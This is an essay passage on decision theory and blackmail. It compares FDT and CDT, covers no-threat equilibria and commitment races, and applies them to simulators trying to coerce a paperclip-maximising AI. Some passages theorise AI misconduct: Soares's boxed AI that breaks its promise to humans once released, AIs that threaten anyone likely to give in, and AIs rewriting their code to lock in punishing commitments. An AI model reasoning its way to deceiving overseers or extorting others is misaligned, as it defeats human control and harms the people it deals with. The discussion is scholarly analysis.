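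Made-up figures show how this could happen. Suppose an unsimulated AI can expect to control 1,000 planets, and the simulators make nine copies of it. The AI then thinks it has a one in ten chance of being unsimulated. If it complies, it gives up one planet if it is unsimulated and gets ten if it is a copy. A copy that refuses gets none. The AI can therefore expect 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 planets if it refuses and 0.1 × 999 + 0.9 × 10 = 108.9 if it complies. Complying is better than refusing, but both are far worse than the 1,000 planets it could expect without the copies. This fits the definition of blackmail that Nesov examined, even though the simulators punish nobody and reward every copy that complies.

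The result depends on the AI averaging over its instances. If it added up their planets instead, refusing would give a total of 1,000 with or without the copies and complying would give 1,089, so the same proposal would be an offer. An AI that averages is worse off because the copies make it less likely to be the instance that gets 1,000 planets.

Matolcsi replied that he was trying to deal with paperclip maximisers, not with AIs that maximise experience weighted by instance, and that he never threatened to destroy any paperclips. This answers the objection for the planets, but not for the graded scheme, which he designed for AIs concerned with their own survival. If such an AI averages over its instances, making copies lowers its expected chance of survival, and the simulators then ask for something in return for raising it again. Letting copies that refuse have up to a 25 per cent chance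 of survival reduces this loss but doesn't remove it.

AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who otherwise defended much of the proposal, conceded in the same discussion that simulating such an AI could be a threat. He thought a deal should still be possible with AIs that were happy to be simulated as long as they got, say, a millionth of the universe. That would suit an AI that valued a millionth of the universe almost as much as the whole. The AI in the example values every planet equally, so the simulators would have to give each copy 1,000 planets even if it refused, and more if it complied. An AI that wants only to survive would be much easier to satisfy, but if the simulators kept every copy running whatever it did, no copy would have any reason to comply.

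## How a logical decision theory refuses a threat

Simulators who torture copies for refusing are making a threat, whichever baseline the target uses. How an LDT agent resists such threats is easiest to follow in a case without simulations, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) call mechanical blackmail in *Functional Decision Theory*. They take the case from Soares and Fallenstein, whose story of the trader and the virus has the same structure.

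A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both herself and her target. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the target perfectly and starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay. The target has just received the letter that the program sends when it starts. Should the target pay?

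### What each theory computes

After receiving the letter, an EDT agent expects to lose $1,000 if it learns that it has paid and $1,000,000 if it learns that it has refused, so it pays. A CDT agent compares the same two losses because the program is already running, and it pays too, like the trader in the virus case. The blackmailer sends letters to these agents because it can foresee that they will pay.

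Yudkowsky and Soares defend a version of LDT called functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent compares the two possible outputs of its decision procedure. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer foresees it and starts the program, and the agent loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", she foresees it and does nothing, and the agent loses nothing. The agent therefore refuses, even if it has already received the letter.

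Yudkowsky and Soares write the rules for CDT and FDT in nearly the same form. Slightly abbreviated, they are:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(F(x) = a))

The symbols have these meanings:

- P is the agent's probability distribution, which gives its credences about the world.
- G is a graph showing which things in the world depend on which others.
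- x is what the agent has observed, in this case the letter.
- a is one of the available acts, paying or refusing.
- V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its expected value under the conditions after the bar.
- argmax_a picks the act a for which that expected value is highest.
- do(…) is an operation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it in the graph and leaves the rest alone.
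- ACT is the agent's physical act, and OBS is its observation.
- F(x) is the output of the agent's FDT procedure when it has observed x. It is a variable in the agent's own model of the world, so the agent can reason about it before knowing its value.

When a CDT agent imagines refusing, the blackmailer's decision stays the same because it is not downstream of ACT in the agent's graph. An FDT agent's graph puts her decision downstream of F(letter), because she based it on a prediction of F(letter).

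A CDT agent takes the letter as given, so its formula includes OBS = x. An FDT agent uses the letter only to choose which output to set, F(letter) instead of F(no letter), so it can still consider a world in which the letter never arrived.

Some game theorists would describe the difference in other terms. A correspondent in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange published by MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, thought that existing decision theories were not wrong. He thought people were writing down problems with good predictors incorrectly, and that FDT showed how to do it correctly.

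### How accurate the blackmailer must be

No real blackmailer predicts perfectly. Suppose she makes the threat exactly when she predicts payment, and her predictions are right with probability a. A target whose policy is to pay receives a threat with probability a and then loses $1,000. A target whose policy is to refuse receives one only when she is wrong, with probability 1 − a, and then loses $1,000,000. Refusing is better if

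(1 − a) × 1,000,000 < a × 1,000.

Dividing both sides by 1,000 and collecting terms gives 1,000 < 1,001a, so a must exceed 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent. If she is right 99.95 per cent of the time, the refuser expects to lose $500 and the payer $999.50. If she is right 99 per cent of the time, the refuser expects to lose $10,000 and the payer $990, so an FDT agent pays.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a slightly different version, in which a payer always receives the threat and the blackmailer's mistakes affect only refusers. If she mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09 per cent of the time, the refuser expects to lose $900 and the payer $1,000, so the agent refuses. The threshold in this version is an error rate of exactly 0.1 per cent. They also say the agent would pay at an error rate of "0.011%", but this looks like a slip for 0.11 per cent, since a refuser would expect to lose only $110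 at the printed figure.

These standards are demanding compared with the one in Newcomb's problem. There, taking one box is the better policy if the predictor is right just over 50.05 per cent of the time, as Soares (2022) notes in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. An agent who takes one box gives up $1,000 for a better chance of $1,000,000, whereas one who refuses the blackmailer risks $1,000,000 to save $1,000.

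If a target loses D by refusing a threat and d by giving in, an FDT agent will refuse only if the predictor's accuracy exceeds D/(D + d). For the trader and the virus, with losses of about $150 million and $100 million, that threshold is only 60 per cent. A blackmailer who is often wrong can get money from an FDT agent if she asks for little enough. Even at 99 per cent accuracy, with $1,000,000 of damage, the agent will pay any demand below about $10,100.

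### When the threat has already arrived

An FDT agent facing a 99.95 per cent accurate blackmailer will occasionally get a letter, refuse to pay and lose $1,000,000 that it could have saved for $1,000. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, considers this insane. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. (Another paper on the theory, Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), did appear in the *Journal of Philosophy*.)

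Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim is certain they will never face anything similar again, so refusing would not deter anyone in future. Schwarz says the victim should obviously pay. A policy of refusing might have prevented the threat, but now that the threat has been made, avoiding it is no longer an option. He admits that this won't convince Yudkowsky and Soares, who have the opposite intuition, and that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

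In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) turns the complaint into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring, it should choose the act with the highest payoff. His example is a choice between two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the agent would take the right one. If she had predicted that the agent would take the left box, she would have put no bomb in it. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases, and the agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict its choices again. FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb.

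Defenders of FDT reply that the agent should judge a policy by the chances of each outcome before the prediction. Abram Demski, an AI-safety researcher who commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, says FDT does best by that standard. A policy of taking the left-hand box saves $100 almost every time, at a one in a trillion trillion risk of burning to death. One commenter on the critique compares the agent facing the bomb to a gambler who has lost a bet at those odds and complains that the bet was irrational.

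MacAskill objects that judging by earlier credences would make someone order an avocado sandwich even after discovering that they prefer hummus. This doesn't follow, because a policy can take new evidence into account. "Order whichever I turn out to like" does better under the earlier credences than "order avocado". A policy of giving in once a threat arrives is different because it makes the threat more likely, whereas ordering hummus doesn't change anyone's tastes.

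Another defender argued on the forum LessWrong that Schwarz's victim shouldn't assume he is real. He might be a version of the victim that the blackmailer imagines while deciding whether to make the threat, and if he refuses, he probably is that imagined version. Schwarz replied that he is certain he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He sees the point of speaking this way but doesn't think it affects what it is rational to do.

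Much of this dispute is about what a theory should assess. MacAskill would apply CDT to dispositions as well as acts. He could then say that paying is the right act and that being someone who refuses is the right disposition. Schwarz suggests giving a CDT agent enough pride that it would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than pay. In mechanical blackmail, the agent would have to value revenge at more than $999,000, and refusing would then have the best consequences even after the letter had arrived. But this changes what the agent wants, and an AI that wants only paperclips would have no reason to make that change unless it expected more paperclips as a result.

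*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) suggests that FDT is a theory of which commitments to make. On this view, everyone should commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. Someone who later refuses a blackmailer is keeping that commitment. The post does not claim that refusing is the rational act at the time.

If this is right, a CDT agent could get the same protection by binding itself early enough to refuse threats. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that CDT and EDT agents would pay for the chance to do so. But the commitment protects a CDT agent only against predictions it can still causally influence. The agent will keep paying a predictor that studied it before it made the commitment. The 2026 post sets this problem aside for humans because nobody has been predicting them in enough detail for it to matter, but simulators who copy an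 AI may be predicting it in that much detail.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on who else is around, since someone might punish agents for following FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair because the outcome depends on how the agent decides rather than on what it does. They can't yet define fairness precisely, and MacAskill thinks this makes the argument weak. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) answers that critics wouldn't examine any other way of making decisions this strictly. In any case, someone who tortures all followers of FDT, even those who comply, gives them no reason to comply.

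### What counts as the same procedure

To apply the FDT formula, an agent needs the graph G, and constructing G requires knowing what depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working this out and call it perhaps the largest open problem in the theory. Part of the difficulty is that a procedure's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so if the procedure outputs "refuse", imagining that it outputs "pay" is like imagining that two numbers have a different sum.

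Schwarz points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if a procedure that refuses had output "pay", the blackmailer both would and would not have sent the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions. An agent also only needs to work out how a predictor's forecast would change if the output were different.

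MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two machines run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to an ordinary one except that it shows a minus sign exactly where the other doesn't. The calculators are doing different sums if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same sums in different notation if the sign marks positive numbers in that country. MacAskill thinks the answer depends entirely on how people choose to read the display, and that the same is true of an agent and a predictor's simulation of it.

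MacAskill also notes that a predictor need not run anything like the agent's decision procedure. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might just know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. FDT would treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. Likewise, an FDT agent would pay a blackmailer who threatened all Scots because Scots usually pay, unless so many Scots reasoned alike that their shared decision changed how often Scots pay. Paying seems right in this case, since one person's refusal would not deter a blackmailer who looks only at nationality. MacAskill objects that somewhere between this blackmailer and one who runs a full simulation, a tiny change in the blackmailer's method must reverse FDT's advice.

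The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, applies the point to near-copies, such as two successive versions of an AI model. He sees no way to say how one would behave if the other's procedure had a different output. An agent could instead use ordinary conditional probabilities, but he argues that this turns FDT into a form of EDT, which avoids some harmless acts only because doing them would be evidence of something bad.

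*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) concedes that the theory has problems of definition but argues that well-defined variants can do what it was meant to do. These problems matter less for mechanical blackmail, because calculating the 99.9 per cent threshold requires only the probability of a threat under each policy, which the description of the case supplies. When those probabilities are not given, an agent would have to estimate how much its policy affects the threatener, and nobody has shown how to do that in general.

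### Simulators who punish refusal

Suppose simulators want to save an unsimulated planet from a paperclip maximiser. They threaten to destroy ten planets' worth of real paperclips if its copies refuse to spare the planet. A maximiser that uses CDT and has a credence of 0.5 that it is a copy will comply, because it takes that credence as given and a threat of this size works at any credence above 1/11.

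An LDT target considers how likely the punishing worlds are under each policy. The simulators build these worlds only to change what the unsimulated AI does. If they expect the AI to comply, the worlds are worth building, and the AI loses a planet. If they expect it to refuse, they don't build the worlds, because they would use up resources on simulations and punishments and save nothing. The AI then keeps its planet, and no copy suffers. The credence of 0.5 that led the CDT target to comply depended on the decision, because if AIs of this kind refuse, there are no punished copies that the AI could be.

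This target receives no letter announcing a threat, so if its policy is to comply, it loses the planet even if no simulators exist. If the simulators mistakenly build the punishing worlds for a refuser with probability e, a refuser expects to lose 10e planets' worth of paperclips and a complier loses one planet. Refusing is better if e is below 10 per cent, which is a much easier condition to meet than the one in mechanical blackmail. But simulators can compensate for poor forecasts by threatening a larger punishment. If the punishment is worth 1,000 planets, refusing is better only if e is below 0.1 per cent.

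Simulators can forecast the AI unusually well by running one copy, without punishing it, and seeing what it does. If the copy has the same program and the same evidence as the original, its choice will match, and the two count as the same procedure without any strained interpretation of their outputs. Simulators who only reason that most AIs would give in are more like the blackmailer who judges by nationality, and one AI's refusal may not deter them.

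The lack of a letter also weakens the objection that refusing is irrational once a threat has arrived. MacAskill's principle applies to agents who know exactly what state the world is in. An AI that has just taken over a planet doesn't know whether it is a copy, or whether anyone is running copies, so it doesn't give up a guaranteed payoff by refusing.

However, the AI has to care about the whole world, not only about the instance it happens to be. A commenter on MacAskill's critique raised this problem in the bomb case. Suppose the predictor's simulation also sees a bomb on the left. A selfish agent might reason that if it is the simulation, its choice makes no difference to it, because the simulation will end at once. If it is real, taking the left box will kill it, so it pays the $100. The commenter argues that updateless decision theory can't give this answer, because it assigns value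 to whole histories of the world and so makes an agent care about its copies.

When simulators torture copies, the simulated instance has more to lose than the real one. A selfish AI that already thinks such copies exist therefore has a reason to comply, although before the simulators made their decision it would have wanted every instance to refuse. Another commenter similarly says of the bomb problem that a selfish agent would have committed to the left-hand box before opening its eyes. A paperclip maximiser has no such conflict because it counts paperclips wherever they are.

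An AI that values existing for its own sake raises a different difficulty. Schwarz describes a man who would be miserable as a parent and who believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them. Similarly, an AI that wants as many copies of itself as possible might comply so that simulators will make them. Such an AI may value the copies more than the planet, which would make the simulators' plan more like a good trade than a threat.

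### Threats that come whatever the target does

The FDT formula allows an agent to give in. Suppose the blackmailer starts her program without trying to predict anyone. The letter then arrives under either policy, so the agent compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays, as a CDT agent would. In a similar example from Soares, someone fills two boxes without regard to what the agent will choose. An LDT agent takes both, which surprises a CDT agent who thought LDT agents always took one.

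Even a few indiscriminate threateners can change the best policy. With the sums in mechanical blackmail, refusing is better than paying only if it makes a threat more than 1,000 times less likely. If one blackmailer in a hundred threatens everybody, and the target can't tell her from the others, a refuser expects to lose at least $10,000 per blackmailer and a payer at most $1,000. The simulated AI can tolerate more indiscriminate threateners. If the punishment is worth ten planets, and all other simulators forecast perfectly, the AI should refuse as long as the chance of facing simulators who punish refusers regardless is below one in ten.

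A blackmailer might deliberately become indiscriminate because she expects LDT agents to pay indiscriminate blackmailers. Her threat then depends on that prediction, and agents who would refuse her even then give her no reason to do this. Whether she or the target can settle on a policy first is a question about the equilibrium between them.

An LDT agent might also refuse an indiscriminate threat because other people will react to its policy. Soares makes the same point with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it. An LDT agent playing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against the rock defects, because the rock will "cooperate" whatever the agent does. But if nine in ten of its possible opponents would cooperate only with someone who cooperates with rocks, the agent cooperates with the rock too. Similarly, refusing an indiscriminate blackmailer costs the target $999,000 more than paying her,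 so refusing is worthwhile if it prevents more than 999 further demands for $1,000.

### LDT agents are not kind

Soares wrote his 2022 post to correct the impression that LDT agents are friendly, especially to one another. Some people had suggested that a paperclip maximiser might leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons. Soares replies that an LDT paperclip maximiser cooperates with another agent only if doing so gets it more paperclips, and that it would turn humans into paperclips if they built it by accident and had nothing to trade.

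Having something to trade may not be enough to make an LDT agent keep a bargain. Soares imagines people who have such an AI locked in a box and will release it in return for half the universe. They inspect its code, don't fully understand it, and guess that there is a 50 per cent chance it will keep its word. They release it because an expected quarter of the universe sounds better than what they would get from the next AI. But they would make the same guess about an AI that intended to betray them. Keeping the bargain therefore doesn't help the AI get out of the box, and breaking it doubles the AI's share, so an LDT agent breaks it. For the bargain to work, the people would have to understand the AI well enough to release it only if it would keep its word.

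An LDT agent therefore refuses threats and keeps bargains under the same condition, which is that the other party's decision responds to what the agent would do and the agent gains from that response. An LDT agent without further scruples would also threaten anyone it expected to give in, including the CDT trader in the virus case. And if the AI refuses simulators who threaten to punish its copies, it goes ahead and uses the unsimulated planet for paperclips, so the people there gain nothing from its refusal.

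## What a no-blackmail equilibrium requires

An LDT agent refuses threats because it expects refusal to discourage them. This works only if would-be threateners have the matching policy of leaving refusers alone. "No-blackmail equilibrium" is an informal name for this pair of policies. Some forum writers call it a "no-threat equilibrium", and neither term is standard in game theory. Leppamaki (2025) models people who threaten to reveal secrets, and uses "blackmail equilibrium" for the opposite case, in which extortion succeeds.

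A small payoff table shows what a no-blackmail equilibrium requires. Each cell lists the target's payoff first and the threatener's second.

| | Target gives in | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener makes the threat | −10, 20 | −100, −1 |
| Threatener makes no threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Here, a threatener who makes the threat cannot back out. If the target refuses, the threatener carries it out, and the target loses 100 while the threatener loses 1.

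### Two equilibria

It is a Nash equilibrium for the threatener to make the threat and the target to give in, because neither can do better by changing only its own policy. The target would lose 100 instead of 10 if it refused, and the threatener would get 0 instead of 20 if it made no threat. In another Nash equilibrium, the target's policy is to refuse and the threatener makes no threat. The threatener would lose 1 by threatening a target that refuses, and the target already gets 0, the most it can get in this game.

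The no-threat equilibrium isn't subgame perfect, for the same reason as in the story of the trader and the virus. Once the threat has been made, the target loses less by giving in, so the only subgame perfect equilibrium is "threaten, give in".

However, the table favours the threatener, who can make a binding commitment while the target has to choose afterwards. In Ellsberg's (1968) *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture from 1959, the victim chooses whether to resist or comply, and the threatener chooses whether to accept or punish. Ellsberg observed that threats are hard to believe because carrying them out is usually costly or irrational. If the threatener in the table could still back down after a refusal, it would, because backing down would get it 0 and punishing gets it −1. A target that foresaw this would refuse. Subgame perfection would then rule out the threat and keep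 the refusal.

The forum post *The game theory of blackmail* concedes that blackmailers' threats are not credible in the game theorist's sense. It argues that people can still make threats that are credible in the ordinary sense, and that this is what matters. If so, it matters just as much whether a target can make its refusal credible.

One way to do that is to have a policy that the threatener can read or predict, because in this game the side that learns the other's policy and adjusts to it is at a disadvantage. If the threatener reacts to the target's policy, a target whose policy is to give in gets threatened and loses 10, while one whose policy is to refuse loses nothing. The target should therefore refuse, which leads to the no-threat equilibrium. But if the target reacts to the threatener's policy, the threatener should threaten unconditionally, because a target that sees this will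 give in.

### The conditions

The no-threat equilibrium needs five conditions:

- The threatener can foresee that the target will refuse.
- Carrying out the threat costs the threatener something.
- Few threateners make threats regardless of what they foresee.
- The target can tell that it is facing a threat.
- The threatener has not already made a commitment that defeats the refusal.

Suppose the threatener assigns probability q to the target giving in. The threat's expected value to the threatener is then 20q − (1 − q), or 21q − 1, which is positive if q is above 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. The threatener is therefore deterred only if it is more than 95 per cent sure that the target will refuse, so a target that keeps its determination to refuse secret gets no protection from it.

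The limit on q depends on how much the threatener loses when a threat fails. If that loss is c instead of 1, the same calculation gives a limit of c/(20 + c). When c is zero, the limit is zero, as it was for Alice's free button.

Some threateners may make the threat without trying to predict whether the target will give in. Let s be their share of potential threateners, and suppose the others threaten only targets that will give in. A target that gives in always faces a threat and loses 10. A target that refuses loses 100 with probability s, so refusing is better if s is below 10 per cent. In mechanical blackmail, the corresponding limit was about one in a thousand because the demand was much smaller relative to the damage.

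Forecasting errors count against the same allowance. If 5 per cent of potential threateners make threats regardless of the target's policy, refusing remains the better policy only if the rest mistake a refuser for a complier less than about 5.3 per cent of the time. If only half of all potential threateners would threaten a known complier, the allowance shrinks to 5 per cent in total, including both mistaken threats and those made regardless of policy.

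A target also has to distinguish threats from ordinary dangers. A captain who throws cargo worth 10 overboard to save a ship worth 100 does not encourage storms, and refusing would only sink the ship. But if captains always throw cargo overboard in storms, someone who wants the cargo has a reason to make an attack look like a storm. A simulated AI has a harder version of this problem because nobody tells it about any threat. It has to work out whether the possible punishers are trying to influence AIs like it or would treat it badly for other reasons.

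The table assumes that the threatener makes only one demand. In Leppamaki's model, the blackmailer can't commit to not coming back for more. If paying once leads to more than ten payments in total, giving in costs the target more than 100, and even a CDT agent that has already received the threat should refuse. Simulators may not have this problem. If they want the AI to rewrite itself irrevocably, as Matolcsi's do, it only has to comply once.

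### Giving in just rarely enough

Mikhail Samin argued in 2024 that a target can deter threats without refusing every one. It can give in at random, as long as it does so rarely enough that the threatener expects to lose by making a threat. Samin adapted this from Yudkowsky's rule for responding to unfair splits of a gain. With the values in the table, the target has to give in with a probability below 1/21. At 4.7 per cent, the threatener expects to lose about 0.01 by making the threat.

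If somebody threatens the target anyway, the target expects to lose about 95.8, compared with 100 if it always refused. The difference is small because this threatener loses so little when a threat fails. If the threatener also lost 100 from a failed threat, the target could give in almost five times out of six and the threat would still be unprofitable. The target would then expect to lose only about 25 when threatened.

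To calculate the right probability, the target has to know the threatener's payoffs. If it knows nothing about them, Samin recommends refusing outright. If it knows a little, it can give in with a probability low enough that it is sure it isn't encouraging threats. Samin would respond the same way to a threatener who has already committed, if the commitment was an attempt to exploit targets who give in to committed threateners.

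The threatener must also be unable to predict the random draw. If it can, it will threaten only when the target is going to give in, so it collects 20 about one time in 21 and never has to carry out a threat. The target would do better against such a threatener by always refusing than by randomizing. Simulators who have copied an AI may be able to predict its draw, because if the AI's own program generates the random number, they can generate it too. The AI would need a source of randomness that they couldn't reproduce.

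A more serious weakness, which also applies to outright refusal, is that simulators may lose very little by punishing. Making a simulated AI suffer might take only a few more computer operations than leaving it alone. If simulators lose 0.001 instead of 1 on a failed threat, with the other payoffs unchanged, the limit falls to 0.001/20.001, or about 0.00005. The gain from one AI that gives in then offsets the loss from punishing 20,000 that refuse. Simulators who see only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the target will give in would expect to gain 0.02 from its compliance and lose 0.001 on punishment.

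A policy of refusal therefore barely deters simulators who are willing to commit to their threats. If they are certain that the target will refuse, they have a reason not to threaten it, but a slight doubt about their copy's accuracy could be enough to remove that reason. If the target does refuse, the punished copies suffer nearly all the harm from the simulators' mistake.

The simulators need resources to build the simulated worlds as well as to carry out the punishments. If building a world takes 0.5, and they would not have built it otherwise, a failed threat uses up 0.501 and the limit rises to about 2.4 per cent. But simulators who were going to run the worlds anyway, perhaps to study how AIs develop, can add the threat with almost no extra resources. The AI cannot find out which kind of simulator it faces. The punishment can also take a lot of resources if the AI cares only about real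 resources, as a paperclip maximiser does.

### Who commits first

In *The Blackmail Equation* (2010), Stuart Armstrong describes a model that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop. A baron has had an affair with a countess and wants her to pay for his silence. If she pays, she loses 10 and he gains 10. If the affair becomes public, they each lose 100. The baron has four tactics, since he can talk or stay silent after either of her choices. He works out how she would respond to each tactic if she took it as settled. She would pay only if his tactic were to talk when she refuses and stay silent when she pays, so he chooses that one.

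The baron's own possible loss of 100 doesn't deter him, because he expects her to pay. Armstrong remarks that the baron could also promise to burn down his palace if she refused, and it would make no difference as long as he could still commit to doing it. The threatener's loss from carrying out a threat protects the target only if the threatener thinks it might actually suffer that loss.

Yudkowsky calls the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". The baron considers how the countess would react to each of his tactics, while she treats his tactic as a fact she can't influence. They can't both have this advantage. If the countess had it instead, she would choose a policy of refusing, and the baron would take that policy as fixed and keep quiet. Her brother, an archduke, could also protect her by threatening to shoot the baron if he blackmailed her, as long as the archduke had the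 same advantage over the baron. The model shows what happens when someone has this advantage, but not how they would get it.

One commenter thought that whoever commits first wins. Another replied that "first" makes no sense for agents whose source code already determines what they will do, and that at most one agent can show the other its policy. A comment on *The game theory of blackmail* similarly says that if both players use updateless decision theory, every game is a simultaneous choice between complete policies. This removes the advantage of committing first, but the payoff table still has two equilibria.

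The countess might give in only to blackmailers who would blackmail even someone who always refuses. But, as in mechanical blackmail, this would give the baron a reason to become that kind of blackmailer. Another of Armstrong's commenters therefore proposed a narrower exception, under which she would still refuse anyone who was deliberately modified to exploit it. To apply this rule, the countess has to know how her blackmailer became so stubborn.

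In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) counts an agent as committing "first" if it commits before learning about other agents' commitments, regardless of clock time. Each agent learns about the others at its own pace. Kokotajlo describes agents that consider only the consequences of their actions as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to anyone who has already made a credible threat, unless they are worried enough about their reputation. They therefore want to commit as early as possible, even though they would make better commitments if they waited and learned more.

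The standard illustration is Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash. In the table, a crash corresponds to a committed threatener meeting a committed refuser. This outcome is far worse for the target, whose payoff is −100, than for the threatener, whose payoff is −1.

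Two agents can end up with the worst result for both without either miscalculating. Suppose the target thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the threatener will threaten regardless, and otherwise expects it to leave refusers alone. The target expects to lose 5 by refusing and 10 by giving in, so it commits to refusing. The threatener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the target will give in. It expects to gain 1.1 by threatening, so it commits to the threat. Each has made the best choice given its beliefs.

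Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide early on to punish bullies severely. They use slightly different mathematical definitions of a fair bargain, so each regards some of the other's reasonable demands as bullying. When they meet many years later, their commitments force them into all-out war. One objection is that an intelligent AI would see this coming. Kokotajlo replies that the commitment race gives it a reason to commit before it is wise enough to do so. Another objection is that people seldom make brutal threats. He replies that an AI might bind itself by altering its code, and might worry less than people do about retaliation and its reputation. He isn't certain, though, that commitment races are a big problem.

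Yudkowsky is more optimistic about very intelligent agents. In a discussion of Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), he argued that an updateless agent can learn anything without weakening its bargaining position, as long as it responds as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said this left open how much the agent's actions should depend on what it learns about others. An agent that adapts more can avoid some conflicts but is easier to exploit. Soto argued that no rule could settle this for every agent, because the best choice depends on the agent's initial beliefs about whom it will meet.

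A commenter suggested that agents could respond to the results of their own calculations while remaining updateless about their observations. Thinking more clearly would then never put them at a disadvantage, and commitment races would have a natural end. Soto replied that other agents might still commit before doing the calculations, to keep the benefits of committing early. He also doubted that greater intelligence would necessarily help. An AI that becomes more intelligent will get better at beating humans at Go, but not at beating an equally intelligent copy of itself. Similarly, more capable bargainers may get better at cheating as well as cooperating.

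DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, questions whether capable agents must converge on the same policy. Even if they share a decision theory, they may model a situation differently or notice different evidence. The best way to bargain also depends on the other bargainers, so AIs with different histories could learn different methods. They may also face important bargains long before they are capable enough to have worked this out. DiGiovanni mostly discusses how agents divide gains, but the argument applies equally to refusing threats.

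A target that always refuses relies on the threatener to notice and adapt. But the target doesn't adapt to the threatener's policy, because that would make it exploitable. DiGiovanni asks why the target should be confident that the threatener won't reason in the same way. If both choose without responding to the other's demands, they are effectively playing a simultaneous game of Chicken. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but thinks the usual arguments for this are overstated.

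*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, proposed that agents could resist each other's influence by not simulating each other until they had made their commitments. Within days, its author added a note reporting a potentially fatal flaw. The author no longer claimed that the proposal would prevent the race, but still thought it might stop slightly incompatible commitments from leading to disaster.

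Simulators have an unusual handicap in such a race, because the target never sees their commitment. The baron can show the countess that he has bound himself, but the simulators can influence an unsimulated AI only if it guesses what they have done. If it doesn't think about them, or concludes that they would leave refusers alone, their commitment achieves nothing. The AI loses this advantage if its reasoning leads it to give in to commitments it imagines, for example because it concludes that the simulators would expect it to give in and so will have committed themselves.

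### Threats against a group

A target may also suffer because other targets give in. *Blackmail, continued*, another of Armstrong's posts, gives the example of American prosecutors who bring a huge number of charges to make defendants plead guilty to a lesser one. Sometimes a defendant refuses, and the prosecutor seeks a severe sentence to keep the threat believable for everyone else. Announcing a refusal in advance doesn't protect the defendant, because the prosecutor may still punish them for the effect on others.

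Suppose a threatener can't tell which members of a group will refuse and has to threaten all or none of them. With the payoffs in the table, threatening the group is worthwhile if more than one member in 21 will give in. If everyone used LDT and knew that the others did, they would all refuse, and nobody would threaten them. But 10 LDT agents in a group with 1,000 CDT agents can't make the threat unprofitable by refusing. An LDT agent in that group loses 100 by refusing and only 10 by giving in, so it should give in too. If the threatener loses only 0.001 by punishing a refuser, the threat is worthwhile even if only about one member in 20,000 will give in.

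Several of Armstrong's commenters suggested that LDT agents could escape blackmail by proving that they were LDT agents. Others pointed out that proof would not be enough. If the threatener spares a proven refuser, other members of the group may expect to be spared too, unless they know that the threatener can tell the difference. The threatener must also pay attention to whom it is threatening, and one commenter compared the typical prosecutor to a simple script that threatens everyone and punishes whoever refuses. The group could also act together, for instance by rewarding the members who lose least by refusing, but this becomes less useful as the proportion of LDT agents falls.

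Simulators who run a copy of each AI can tell their targets apart more easily than a prosecutor can, so they could punish only the types of AI that might be persuaded. But an AI that usually gives in might realize that refusers go unpunished and decide to become a refuser. To prevent this, simulators might commit to punishing refusers of every type. An AI that would have been safe if no other kind existed could then suffer because simulators want other AIs to believe that refusers get punished.

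### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied what happens when each player can inspect the other's policy. In a program game, the players submit computer programs to play for them, and each program can read the other's source code before it chooses. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so neither player can do better by submitting a different program. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, explains the idea in Filan's interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026).

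Oesterheld's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player can take 1 or give the other player 3. Two selfish players get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. They get 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so cooperation is an equilibrium. DiGiovanni adds that CDT agents can use this method too, because reading code is an ordinary causal process.

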